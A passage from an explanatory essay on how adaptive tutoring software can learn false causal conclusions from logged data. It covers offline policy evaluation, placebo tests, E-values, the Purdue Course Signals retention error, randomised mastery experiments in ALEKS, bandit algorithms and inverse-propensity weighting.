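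The proof shows how to work out causes from the points where the program's best decision switches. An example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, makes this easier to see. A tutor has to forecast whether a student will pass a quiz, and it gets a point if it is right. The school gives everyone a review, after which 70% would pass. It then marks a randomly chosen share of students as failing whatever they wrote. If q is the share whose results stand, the proportion who pass is 0.70 × q, and the best forecast switches from "pass" to "fail" when this drops below 0.50, at q = 5/7. Someone who knew only where the tutor switches could calculate

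P(pass | do(review)) = 0.50 / (5/7) = 0.70

Repeating this for every variable reveals the causal structure of everything that affects the payoff. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of the kind it covers, except some with very finely tuned probabilities. If the program's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the model can still be reconstructed, with errors that grow in proportion to this shortfall, which researchers call regret.

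A tutor trained in one setting doesn't meet these conditions. It would have to keep making good choices after every change to anything that affects the result, such as when the school changes its textbook, allows calculators or moves mathematics to the afternoon. Good results at one school under one timetable don't show that it would.

The original theorem also excludes cases where a decision affects the payoff by changing the environment, as in tutoring, where a tutor chooses problems to change what students know. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, but their result still applies only to agents that can adapt to changes in the environment. Their shorter paper assumes the best possible policy under every change, and they describe the extension to nearly optimal policies as work in progress.

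The theorem establishes that a robust program must have a causal model, but not that acting makes a program robust. Richens and Everitt point out that a program can't learn such a model, and so can't be robust, when its training data don't contain enough information to identify the model. The theorem therefore implies that a tutor with no evidence about easy sets will make bad decisions under some changes.

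Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the demands by considering average performance on a set of tasks. The tasks are bets on how often an action will lead to a particular result, such as whether it will do so more than 60 times in 100 tries. When the program can observe the environment fully, the average error in the probabilities that its bets reveal is at most

t/√n + regret/c + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

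where n is the number of tries in each bet. For one choice of the theorem's constants, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With an average regret of 2%, the first two terms add up to about 0.20 for bets on 100 tries and about 0.05 for bets on 10,000. For a single try they exceed 1, so the formula says nothing about the error.

Nayebi notes that purely short-sighted goals don't require an accurate model, so a tutor that learns only from the student's next answer may not learn one. Good performance also requires a program to learn a distinction only if the tasks test it. Finally, a tutor can't directly observe what a student knows. When a program observes only part of its environment, good performance still requires some kinds of memory and prediction, but it no longer guarantees that anyone could recover the underlying probabilities from the program's choices.

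### Reinforcement learning with real students

Reinforcement learning for tutoring is an old idea. In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the mathematics of sequential decisions, suggested that computers could adapt the order of lessons to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood tested such a program on students in 1962 and found preliminary evidence that its policy changed as more results came in.

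In most later projects, researchers instead fitted a student model to data and then calculated the best policy for that model. Few of these projects dealt with how much to explore, so the argument from acting hardly applies to them.

By 2019, more than half of the published experiments had found that policies from reinforcement learning taught significantly better than the simpler policies they were compared with. That is encouraging, although a policy can beat a poor one without being good, and failed experiments may be less likely to be published. Reinforcement learning worked best when researchers constrained it with psychological theories of how people learn. The psychologist Richard Atkinson, for example, built forgetting into his model for teaching German vocabulary. In such cases, some of the causal knowledge came from the researchers rather than the software's own trials.

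*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that started without any course data and assigned activities to online learners. The system's policy compared favourably with two simpler ones when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. This is evidence that learning from scratch can work, but the combined result doesn't necessarily mean that students learned more.

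Simulations are a less reliable guide, because simulated students learn in whatever way the student model assumes. In the first section's example, the fitted learning rate was 0.15 for lesson A and 0.10 for lesson B, possibly because A had quicker students. If 40% of simulated students know the skill at the start, 73% will know it after five rounds of A and 65% after five rounds of B. Developers would therefore predict a gain of about 9 points from switching to A. If both lessons really have a rate of 0.12, 68% of students will know the skill after five rounds of either one, and switching will produce no gain. Simulating more students would make the prediction more precise but would not correct this error.

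Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, write that new ways of teaching often fail to improve results, and look for better ways to predict this before an experiment. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, cite their work for the point that policies optimised on simulated students may fail with real ones. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations* (2015), a study of an educational game, compares policies using existing data. It also avoids simulation, because processes such as student engagement are poorly understood.

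### A difficulty policy learned from old logs

In their own study, from June 2026, Girard and colleagues also learned from existing data. They used two sets of ASSISTments logs, plus logs from RoboMission, which teaches programming, and Pix, which teaches digital skills. The Pix logs alone cover 100,000 students and nearly 3 million answers. The researchers wanted to find a policy that chooses a problem's difficulty based on a student's ability better than the platforms had.

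Their reward for a right answer is the problem's difficulty, measured from the easiest problem in the logs. A wrong answer earns nothing. Under the Rasch formula, the expected reward is

(difficulty − lowest difficulty) × p

where p is the chance of a right answer. Harder problems earn more but students solve fewer of them, and the expected reward is highest when

p = 1 − 1/(difficulty − lowest difficulty)

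The success rate that maximises this reward therefore depends on the difficulty of the easiest problem available. For a student with an ability of 0, that rate is 73% on Pix, where the lowest difficulty is −4.75, and 47% in the 2015 ASSISTments logs, where the lowest difficulty is −1.76. There is no obvious educational reason for the difference. The rate is also lower for weaker students. On Pix, it is about 58% for an ability of −2 and 81% for an ability of 2. Girard and colleagues describe the reward as a measure of well-matched challenge, not of learning.

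The method gives each student a single ability score for the whole period, as if she learned nothing. It calculates this score from her complete record, including answers she gave after the choice in question. A working tutor would have to use a running estimate, which is least accurate for new students.

The method also requires the propensity of each choice, meaning the probability that it would be made, which the logs didn't contain. The researchers estimated it from the student's ability and position in the sequence. But Girard and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms may also have used recent answers and that students may have chosen some problems themselves. If students take on hard problems mostly when they feel sure of the topic, estimates based on the logs will overstate how well others of the same ability would do when a tutor assigns those problems.

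Overlap was also limited. Pix gave every student the same first problem, so the researchers left out that round. In the 2009 ASSISTments logs, students of all abilities received problems from a narrow range of difficulty, so the logs gave little evidence about problems outside that range.

For each set of logs, the researchers learned four policies from 80% of the students and estimated each policy's reward on the rest by reweighting the logged answers. The table shows the best of the four, which biases the gains slightly upward.

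| Logs | Estimated reward, platform's choices | Estimated reward, best learned policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 7% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.882 | 1.093 | 24% |
| RoboMission | 1.981 | 2.426 | 22% |
| Pix | 2.171 | 3.016 | 39% |

In the 2009 logs, a predicted gain also disappeared before any student could test it. The researchers calculated the policy that would be best if the Rasch formula were exactly right. According to the formula, this policy would raise the reward by 21%, from 0.651 to 0.787, but according to the reweighted logs, it would lower the reward by 16%, from 0.641 to 0.537. The Rasch formula fitted these logs worse than any of the others, and it seems to have overestimated how often students would solve harder problems.

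Girard and colleagues didn't try any of the policies on students. Checking the policies against held-out students' data doesn't replace such a test, because the same platforms had chosen those students' problems in the same way. The 39% gain on Pix is therefore a predicted gain in reward, which could be wrong if unrecorded reasons influenced which problems students got. For future studies, they recommend that platforms explore deliberately and publish how they chose each problem.

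## How to detect a learned causal error

A randomised trial could show whether the gain that Girard and colleagues predicted on Pix is real, but schools and developers can often find signs of a learned causal error without one. The simplest tests require only a login or a spreadsheet.

### Reading the policy

Teachers can check how the tutor treats different kinds of student and look for rules that make no sense. A doctor who read the pneumonia rules could tell at once that asthma doesn't protect people with pneumonia. In the hypothetical school with hard and easy sets, a teacher might ask why a student who fails most easy problems gets the same set as the best student in the year.

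If nobody can read the tutor's policy, a school can test it with invented students. Comparing the work given to two accounts with identical answers, only one of which has asked for hints, will show whether the tutor treats requests for help as a reason to give easier work. This takes an afternoon, but a handful of accounts will miss rules that apply only to rare combinations of inputs.

Developers can also inspect a model's fitted parameters. González-Brenes and Huang, in *Your model is predictive*, mention student models that predict fewer correct answers as a student practises more. Taken literally, such a model implies that students are better off without teaching.

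Teachers who read the system's rules will catch only the ones that look wrong. The idea that harder problems teach more sounds plausible, so a teacher might well approve a rule that gives everyone hard sets. Teachers may also reject a good rule, such as mixed-order practice, which did very well in Rohrer and Taylor's experiment but looks like bad teaching while it is happening.

### Promised and realised results

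The platform in the constructed school estimated that 78% of students would pass with hard sets, but 60% did. If the estimate had been right, chance would rarely have made the pass rate among 2,000 students differ from it by more than 2 points. In a single class of 30, chance could have produced a 15-point difference.

This check takes almost no effort, but someone has to write the forecast down before the change. Before signing a contract, a school can ask the vendor for a forecast that includes a number, a date and the name of the test.

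The school should also compare the new result with the old one, because a policy can fall short of its predicted pass rate and still be an improvement. Matching every student to the right set, for example, would produce a pass rate of 70%, which is below the predicted 78% but above the 67% who passed under the teachers. The new version's pass rate was 60%, which is 18 points below the prediction and 7 points below the teachers' rate.

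An easier exam could hide the shortfall, and a harder one could create a shortfall where there was no error. Liu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in US courts. New Jersey replaced judges' discretion over pretrial detention with an algorithmic risk assessment, and detention then fell by 67%. But such tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms of prosecution, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall they caused. Comparing results with a second school that sits the same exam but keeps the old software partly guards against this problem.

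The check also happens only after students have sat the exam. It tests only the action the platform took, so it can't correct the estimate for easy sets.

### Why accuracy on held-out logs can't reveal the error

Developers would prefer a test that they can run before release, and the usual one is accuracy on students whose data was left out of training. This test fails in the constructed school because teachers chose those students' sets too. To show how little a high score can mean, González-Brenes and Huang built a model that they knew was useless for adapting practice.

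They used about 1.2 million answers from 25,000 students on a commercial mathematics program that didn't adapt to the student. Their model forecasts the chance p of a right answer on each skill from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline for the skill + b × number of earlier right answers

b was not allowed to be negative, and only the skills for which it came out at zero were kept. For those skills, the model's forecast never changes, whatever the student does. A tutor that used the model to decide when a student had practised enough would give no practice on easy skills and endless practice on hard ones. Yet the model's AUC on new students was 0.85, because it had learned which skills were hard.

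González-Brenes and Huang suggest replaying the logs instead. For each student, they count the problems a tutor would have set before the forecast reached 60%, and calculate the share of later problems the student got right. The useless model scored 0.18 on the second measure, the same as a rule that always forecasts a right answer. They also used the replay to compare two ways of dividing the curriculum into skills.

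| Skill list | AUC | Problems set per student | Share of later problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 broad skills | 0.69 | 55.7 | 0.41 |
| 90 narrow skills | 0.74 | 88.1 | 0.36 |

A developer who went by AUC would choose the narrow skills, which require 58% more practice and have the lower success rate afterwards.

The replay is closer to what a school cares about, but it doesn't measure a causal effect either. Every student in these logs kept practising because the program had no rule for stopping. Their later answers benefited from practice that an adaptive tutor would have skipped, so the replay can't show what happens to students who stop early. González-Brenes and Huang present it as a way to supplement randomised trials, not replace them.

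### Outcomes the action can't have changed

Help given today cannot affect yesterday's score. If students who opened an explanation today also did worse yesterday than students who didn't open one, the two groups already differed, and the explanation may not have caused today's gap. Statisticians call yesterday's score a placebo outcome, or a negative control.

In the constructed school, the platform had no data on which students were strong, but the school had last term's test results. Suppose 80% of strong students and 40% of struggling ones passed that test. Then 72% of the students given hard sets had passed it, compared with 48% of those given easy sets. The two groups differed by 24 points before anyone opened a set, and an analyst could find this gap in an hour with a spreadsheet. The gap should be enough to stop the release, though it doesn't measure the bias exactly. Subtracting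 it from the 22-point gap in the logs gives an effect of −2 points, when the true effect is −5.

A placebo outcome is good at detecting lasting differences between students but bad at detecting temporary ones. In the hint button example, suppose confusion on one problem is unrelated to confusion on the previous one. Students who ask for a hint would then have done just as well on the previous problem as students who don't, so the placebo gap would be zero even though the error remained. The same could happen in the placebo test that Vanacore and colleagues ran.

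Researchers also can't use an earlier score as a placebo once they have adjusted for it, because the adjustment makes the groups equal on that score even if they differ in other ways. They need to leave at least one earlier result out of the adjustment to use as the placebo.

The same idea works with actions. If students who do the platform's optional French exercises gain as much in mathematics as students who do its optional mathematics exercises, the students' keenness is a more likely explanation for the gains than the mathematics practice.

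### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from the possibility that the logs lack a confounder and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain the result. For outcomes such as passing or failing, a common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It uses the risk ratio RR, the pass rate in one group divided by the pass rate in the other:

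E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the constructed school, RR is 0.78 / 0.56 = 1.39, so the E-value is 1.39 + √(1.39 × 0.39), or about 2.1. A hidden trait could explain away the whole gap if it were 2.1 times as common among students with hard sets and also multiplied the chance of passing by 2.1. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

The trait in this school is strong enough. Strong students make up 80% of the group with hard sets and 20% of the group with easy ones, a ratio of 4. With hard sets, 90% of strong students pass and 30% of struggling ones do, a ratio of 3. The most that such a trait can distort the risk ratio is a factor of

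(4 × 3) / (4 + 3 − 1) = 2

The hidden trait could therefore turn a true ratio as low as 0.70 into the observed 1.39. The actual ratio is 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92, so the trait reverses the apparent direction of the effect.

The developers couldn't have calculated the 4 or the 3, because the logs don't record which students are strong. But they could have asked a teacher whether any trait might be twice as common in one group and also double the chance of passing, and the teacher would have named one immediately. An E-value is useful only when someone who knows the students can judge whether such a trait is plausible.

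The E-value also depends on whether the developers count passes or failures. If they compare failures, the ratio is 0.44 / 0.22 = 2 and the E-value is 3.4, which makes the same result look more robust. When the outcome is a score, researchers can use measures such as the robustness value in Vanacore and colleagues' study, which is how much of the variation in both the action and the outcome a hidden trait would have to explain to overturn the result.

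Passing a sensitivity analysis does not prove that an effect is causal. The apparent harm from explanations on ASSISTments passed one but disappeared with a different comparison group. The E-value also addresses only confounding, not errors caused by copied answers or by weaker students leaving a group and making it look better.

### Comparing schools, years and earlier policies

If hard sets really add 22 points, they should add a similar amount in schools where teachers assign sets differently. The table shows four schools, each with equal numbers of strong and struggling students, that differ only in how teachers assign sets. In all four, hard sets have the same effects as before, an average loss of 5 points.

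| Students whom teachers match to the right set | Pass rate, hard sets | Pass rate, easy sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 53% | +31 |
| 80% | 78% | 56% | +22 |
| 60% | 66% | 62% | +4 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 60% | 65% | −5 |

A developer with logs from all four schools would find that the gap depends on how teachers assign the sets, which is a strong sign that the sets don't cause it. One school can make the same comparison over time if its assignment rule has changed.

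A gap can be stable across schools and years without being causal. If teachers everywhere match 80% of students, the gap will be 22 points in every school and every year, and data from a hundred schools will lead to the same wrong conclusion. Correlations produced by common human habits, such as keen students doing more of everything, can be very stable.

A gap that varies between schools can also reflect real effects, since giving every student hard problem sets would help a school of mostly strong students and harm one of mostly struggling students. Developers therefore need to compare schools that have similar students but different rules for assigning problem sets. This requires data from many schools and some knowledge of how each one assigns the sets.

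### Course Signals and the chocolates

Another test is to run the same analysis on invented data in which the true effect is known, and check whether it finds that effect. The best-known example in education concerns Course Signals, which Purdue University built to warn students at risk of failing a course. It combined their marks, background and activity on the course website into a red, yellow or green light.

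In 2012, Pistilli, Arnold and Bethune reported in EDUCAUSE Review how many students in one cohort had stayed at Purdue.

| Courses with Signals | Students | Still there after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

They concluded that Signals improved retention, and Purdue later claimed a 21% gain for students who took two courses that used it. Other companies modelled their own warning systems on Signals.

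Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology, explained the error in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post on his blog Hapgood. Students who leave early take fewer courses, so they have fewer chances to take one with Signals. If a quarter of courses use it, a student who leaves after four courses has a 26% chance of having taken two or more with Signals. (The post says 16%, but its other figures imply 26%.) A student who completes ten courses has about a 75% chance. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* quotes Caulfield's comparison to car accidents. People who have had many accidents live longer on average, because every extra year of life is another chance to have one.

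Alfred Essa, then at the publisher McGraw-Hill, built a simulation of the argument. He replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate", gave the chocolates no effect, and still found that students who received more chocolates were more likely to stay enrolled.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose 1,000 students take five courses a semester, 150 leave after the first semester and the other 850 finish the year. Suppose also that 5% of courses, chosen at random, use Signals, and that it has no effect on retention. On average, retention will be 81% among students with no Signals course, 90% among those with one and 96% among those with two or more. This reproduces most of Purdue's one-year pattern.

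The same calculation weakens one of Caulfield's points. Two years later, students with one Signals course were no more likely to stay than students with none, and he argued that his model predicts this as more courses adopt the software. But in the simple version above, the odds of staying are twice as high with one Signals course as with none, whatever share of courses use it. Something else must have changed too. Signals may have run mainly in large introductory courses, which well-prepared students often skip. If so, as it spread, the group with no Signals courses may have contained a growing share of these students.

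Pistilli and colleagues used this fact to explain an awkward result of their own. Among students with two or more Signals courses, 38.7% graduated within four years, compared with 41.2% of those with none. The researchers attributed the difference partly to which students have to take introductory courses, but they didn't apply the same caution to their retention results. When reporters asked about the criticism, Pistilli called the work "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates", according to a report quoted on downes.ca.

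Purdue could have easily corrected the error by counting only the Signals courses that students took in their first semester, when everyone was still enrolled, and comparing students who took the same number of courses. In the simulated data, every group would then have a retention rate of 85%.

A simulation shows that a pattern can arise without an effect, but not that there was no effect. In EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013), Caulfield himself thought a smaller benefit was likely. Purdue's results on grades don't have this flaw, because they compare a course with an earlier semester of the same course. In psychology, for instance, the share of A and B grades rose from 56% to 65%, although these were different students and may have sat different exams.

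A programmer can run such a simulation in about a day, using only a clear account of the analysis and no student data. It will miss any source of error that nobody thinks to include. Exposing a fault also does not always stop people from repeating the claim. A report on US public radio repeated the rise from 83% to 97% the following year (Feldstein, 2014, *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals*).

### Setting logs beside an experiment

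The most informative way to check a method is to apply it to old logs and then run a randomised experiment on the same question. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues did this in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (2025) for ALEKS, a mathematics and chemistry tutor owned by their employer. A student can meet the lower of ALEKS's two mastery rules with two right answers in a row, and the higher with three. The researchers asked which rule leads students to remember more when a topic comes up again in a later assessment.

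In the raw logs, students remembered noticeably more of the topics they had learned under the lower rule. But ALEKS used that rule for topics a student might already know, and the higher rule for topics she probably didn't. In 2022 the researchers compared topics just on either side of the cutoff between the two, as Perdomo and colleagues did with the dropout labels in Wisconsin. In this comparison, students remembered more of the topics they had learned under the higher rule, by less than 2 percentage points for most of the intervals tested.

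They then randomised the rule for a tenth of all topics, from April 2023 to November 2024. In 1.4 million later answers from about 806,000 students, the higher rule again did better, mostly by less than 2 points, and its advantage again shrank as weeks passed. The estimate from the raw logs had the wrong sign, while the estimate from the cutoff method was within a point or two of the experimental result.

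The experiment also has a limitation. Students mastered 78.9% of topics under the higher rule and 80.9% under the lower one, and the researchers could test memory only for mastered topics. The higher rule may therefore have excluded some weakly learned topics as well as adding practice. It took an average of 6.6 minutes a topic instead of 5.1, so a school might reasonably prefer the lower rule.

The "doer effect" is a harder case. Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015) found in *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* that doing interactive practice in an open online course was more closely associated with learning than watching videos or reading. The courseware company VitalSource states in its 2021 slides that practice has six times the effect size of reading and that research has shown the effect to be causal.

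The evidence for a causal effect of that size is weaker than the slides suggest. Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016) wrote that the most rigorous way to confirm causation is through randomised experiments, which are expensive. They analysed existing course data instead, and VitalSource's replications also use logs. *The Doer Effect at Scale* covers 18,546 students in seven courses, but students who work hard probably practise more in every course, so the association between practice and learning could be just as stable across courses if effort explained much of it. *The Doer Effect*, from the same company, reports that student characteristics did not account for the results, though a university's records are unlikely to measure effort well.

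Randomised experiments support the direction of the claim. *Practice with feedback versus lecture* (Asher, Sana and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with short statistics lessons, in which participants who had only practice and feedback learned at least 15% faster. Participants in every condition with practice also did far better than those who had only lectures, according to The Learning Scientists' *Motivation Effects and Efficiency of Retrieval Practice over Lecture* (2025). This second comparison is the closest to the doer effect.

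The size of the bias remains uncertain. The factor of six is a ratio between two associations in logs, and the 15% is the time saved when practice replaces lectures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the bias. The experiments also used different lessons from those in the logged courses. They show that practice causes learning, but not that an extra hour of practice teaches as much as six hours of reading.

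*Can Motivated Students Do More Activities?* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Asher and colleagues, 2025) found no doer effect on test scores in the logs of an online Java textbook. Only 92 of the 1,060 students took both the first and the last test. Among them, an increase of one standard deviation in completed activities was associated with a final score 0.09 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.15), which is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Because the comparison includes only students who stayed to the end, it also misses any effect the activities had on whether students finished.

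### Testing without the code

A school can run most of these tests without seeing the tutor's code, as long as its contract lets it export its own records.

| Test | What the school needs |
|---|---|
| Invented students | A few spare accounts |
| Promised against realised results | The vendor's written forecast and the exam results |
| Placebo outcome | A list of who received what, and marks from before |
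| E-value | Two pass rates and a teacher who knows the students |
| Comparison between schools | The same lists from schools that assign work differently |
| Simulation | A full description of the vendor's analysis |

Measuring accuracy on held-out logs and replaying a new policy usually require the vendor's student model, so a school has to trust the vendor's figures. The school loses little by ignoring the accuracy figure when judging whether the tutor's choices help students.

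Unlike a single school, a regulator can pool results from many small classes and compare schools that a vendor would rather not have compared. It can also require vendors to file their forecasts before each major release and to keep a record of what the tutor gave students and why. Without that record, even a regulator with full access to the code may be unable to work out later why one student got a hard problem and another didn't.

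## How to correct it: random assignment, adjustment and better student models

The most reliable correction is to make some of the tutor's choices at random, so that its logs always contain a fair comparison. Suppose the platform in the constructed school, which gives everyone hard sets, starts giving easy sets to a randomly chosen 5% of students. The pass rates will settle near 65% for easy sets and 60% for hard ones, and the developers will see that easy sets are better on average.

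### The price of a random share

In a small trial, luck can hide a 5-point difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

students. With rates of 60% and 65%, that is about 1,470 students per group. With a 5% share, about 750 students have to get easy sets, which takes 15,000 students in total. A school with 2,000 students a year would need seven and a half years, while a platform that serves eight such schools would need about one.

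The table shows roughly how many passes each design would cost before it gave an answer.

| Design | Students with easy sets | Students with hard sets | Passes lost if easy sets are 5 points worse | Passes lost if easy sets are 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 1,470 | 1,470 | 74 | 74 |
| 5% share | 750 | 14,250 | 38 | 710 |

Randomly assigning a small share of students gives few of them the worse set if the current policy is right, but if it is wrong, most students keep getting the worse set while the evidence builds up. Developers who seriously doubt a policy should therefore first run a trial that splits students equally between the sets, and then keep randomly assigning a small share to notice later changes.

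The average also hides two larger effects, which are easier to detect. Hard sets lower struggling students' pass rate by 20 points and raise strong students' by 10. If the platform can tell the two groups apart, a 5% share would probably be enough to detect both effects with about 5,200 students instead of 15,000.

### Minimum probabilities and stored propensities

Most tutors give different students different work. Suppose the platform adopts the better rule, which gives hard sets to strong students and easy sets to struggling ones. Its developers can set a minimum probability of 5% for each set, so that one strong student in twenty gets an easy set and one struggling student in twenty gets a hard one. For every choice, they should log the tutor's estimate of the student at that moment, the version of the policy, the options with their probabilities, and the option the tutor served. They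 then won't have to reconstruct the probabilities later, as Girard and colleagues had to do for ASSISTments and Pix.

ALEKS, whose mastery rules the last section described, works much like this. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues explain in *Going for the Gold (Standard)* that each time a student starts a topic, the tutor has a 5% chance of applying the higher rule and a 5% chance of applying the lower one. Otherwise, it applies its usual rule. The experiment therefore affects about one in ten of each student's topics, and nobody spends a year under the worse rule. However, it can't show what a whole year under one rule would do.

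The higher rule took two more actions per topic on average, where an action is answering a question or looking at an explanation. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest that ALEKS could use the lower rule whenever a student's first answer on a topic is right, because the extra practice seemed to help struggling students more, at least at first. But later recall was two percentage points better under the higher rule in both groups, at 67% versus 65% for students who began with a right answer and 57% versus 55% for those who began with a wrong one. This gives little reason to treat the two groups differently.

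Making a share of recommendations at random can also improve the model. In *Epsilon non-Greedy*, Sani, Hosseini and Rabiee (2023) train a small model only on random recommendations, then train a larger model on all the data. They penalise the larger model for departing from the small model's predictions on combinations that nobody has tried, which makes it less likely to repeat the biases of past recommendations. The method beat others in simulations of repeated retraining on two sets of recommendation data, neither of which came from tutoring software.

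### Bandits

With a fixed share, the tutor keeps giving the worse set at the same rate even as the evidence against it grows. A bandit algorithm instead shifts students towards whatever seems to be working. Thompson sampling, the best-known kind, draws a plausible pass rate for each set, given the results so far, and assigns the next student the set with the higher draw. If 13 of 20 students have passed with easy sets and 48 of 80 with hard ones, the next student would have a little over a 60% chance of getting an easy set.

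Bandits give fewer students the option that looks worse, which helps the students in the experiment but weakens the evidence. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) reports that bandits often miss real differences because too few students get that option. They also tend to produce more false positives than a trial with equal groups.

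Suppose an explanation leads to a right answer half the time. A tutor tries it on two students, drops it if both get the next problem wrong, and otherwise gives it to 98 more. In a quarter of such experiments, the tutor drops the explanation with a recorded success rate of zero. In the rest, the recorded rate averages about 50%. The average across all experiments is 38%, which is too low because after early bad luck the tutor stops collecting the data that would have corrected the rate.

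Inverse-propensity weighting removes this bias. It divides each result by the probability that the student would get the action:

estimate for action a = (1/n) × sum, over students who got a, of result / propensity

where n counts all the students, including those who got something else. Suppose that after two failures the tutor still gives the explanation to 5% of the remaining students. Each right answer among them counts as 20, and over many experiments the estimate averages exactly 50%. The price is noise. Only about five of those 98 students get the explanation, and one more right answer moves the estimate by 20 points. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) describes the same trade-off in general: weighting removes the bias, but extreme estimates become more common as propensities approach zero.

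If a bandit gives explanation A to half the students in September and to 90% in May, most of A's results come from students who have had a year of lessons. Developers can also correct for this by using the stored propensities to weight the results.

Setting a minimum probability for each option limits the noise, but Li and colleagues propose a more flexible remedy. Their algorithm draws a plausible success rate for each option. If the two draws are closer than some threshold, such as 10 percentage points, it picks an option at random with equal probability. Otherwise it draws again and assigns the option with the higher draw. The result is close to an ordinary randomized trial when the options seem similar, while students mostly get the better option when they don't. In simulations, the algorithm reduced false positives and detected more real differences when those differences were small.

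Bandit algorithms also need quick results. In the hypothetical school, students take the unit test after they have all finished their sets, so the algorithm could use the results only for the next year group.

### Platforms for experiments

Few schools could build any of this themselves, but several platforms offer it. *E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a free ASSISTments tool that outside researchers can use to run randomised trials. According to Prihar's *Integrating Personalized Learning into Online Education* (2023), in a typical ASSISTments experiment the platform randomly gives students who open an assignment either a new kind of tutoring or no additional tutoring, and records how they do.

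*An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes CTAT+TutorShop, which lets researchers build variants of a tutor and test students before and after they use them. UpGrade, an open-source system from Carnegie Learning, can assign whole classes as well as single students to conditions, which helps when classmates share their work. The MOOClet framework lets instructors put several versions of an explanation or email into a course and assign them using either fixed probabilities or a bandit algorithm.

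*Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (2022) reports a trial that used Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, to choose between homework reminder emails. The results suggested no difference between the versions. Bandits often miss real differences, so this is weaker evidence of no difference than the same result from equal-sized groups would be. Prihar developed a bandit for ASSISTments that did at least as well as similar algorithms and still allowed an unbiased analysis of the data.

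### Experimenting on pupils

Many parents would object to software that chooses their child's work by chance. Children can't give informed consent, school is compulsory, and some pupils will get the worse version.

The usual reply is that schools already experiment on all their students without learning from it. When the platform started giving every student hard sets, it changed how 2,000 people a year were taught without knowing the effect, and it kept no comparison group. If teachers don't know which of two acceptable sets is better, assigning one at random puts no student at a predictable disadvantage, and later students benefit from the result.

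That reply holds only while the uncertainty is real. Once the results show that hard sets lower struggling students' pass rate by 20 points, the developers should stop randomly assigning hard sets to those students, because every five assigned mean one fewer pass on average. The reply also fails for decisions that are difficult to undo, such as making a child repeat a year.

Experiments on pupils should not be secret. ALEKS obtains consent through its terms of service and privacy notice, which state that the company uses anonymised data for product improvement and research. A pupil can hardly refuse those terms if her school has chosen the software. Such consent seems acceptable for an experiment that requires one more right answer on a tenth of topics. An experiment that could affect grades should have an independent ethics review, a plain notice to parents and a way to opt out. If families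 opt out before the random assignment, the comparison remains fair, although it no longer covers their children.

### Reweighting old logs

Inverse-propensity weighting can also correct logs from before anyone randomised, but then the developers have to work out the propensities. Suppose they recover an old test that identifies exactly which students in the constructed school are strong. The teachers gave hard sets to 80% of strong students and 20% of struggling ones, so the estimates are

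hard sets: (720/0.80 + 60/0.20) / 2,000 = (900 + 300) / 2,000 = 0.60

easy sets: (160/0.20 + 400/0.80) / 2,000 = (800 + 500) / 2,000 = 0.65

These are the true figures. Without the test, the developers know only that half of all students got hard sets, so they estimate every propensity as 0.50, and weighting returns the misleading 78% and 56%.

A real test would identify strong students less accurately. In the last section's example, 80% of strong students and 40% of struggling ones had passed last term's test. If the teachers relied on their own knowledge of each student and ignored that test, weighting by it gives 76% for hard sets and 57% for easy ones. The apparent advantage of hard sets shrinks only from 22 points to 19, although their true effect is a loss of 5. A vendor could truthfully call this result "adjusted for prior attainment", even though the adjustment removed only 3 of the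 27 points of error.

Weighting also requires overlap, which means no propensity can be zero. Propensities close to zero are nearly as bad because they make the estimate noisy. If the teachers had given hard sets to only 10 of the 1,000 struggling students, each of the 10 would represent 100 students, and one more pass among them would raise the school-wide estimate by 5 points. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which brings back some of the bias.

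The propensities need not be perfect. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, study software that recommends papers for researchers to cite. In their example, researchers see 90% of the papers in their own field and 60% of those in another, and cite 80% of the papers they see in each. The raw records show citation rates of 72% and 48%, and dividing these by the propensities, 0.9 and 0.6, restores the 80%. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, weighting has less bias than the raw records unless the estimated propensities are much too low. If the true propensity is 0.6, any estimate between 0.43 and 1 reduces the bias. Their proof treats exposure as the only source of bias, so it does not cover confounders like the teachers' knowledge.

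### Two chances to be right

A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a forecast. For each action, it calculates

average over all students of: forecast + (1 if the student got the action, otherwise 0) × (result − forecast) / propensity

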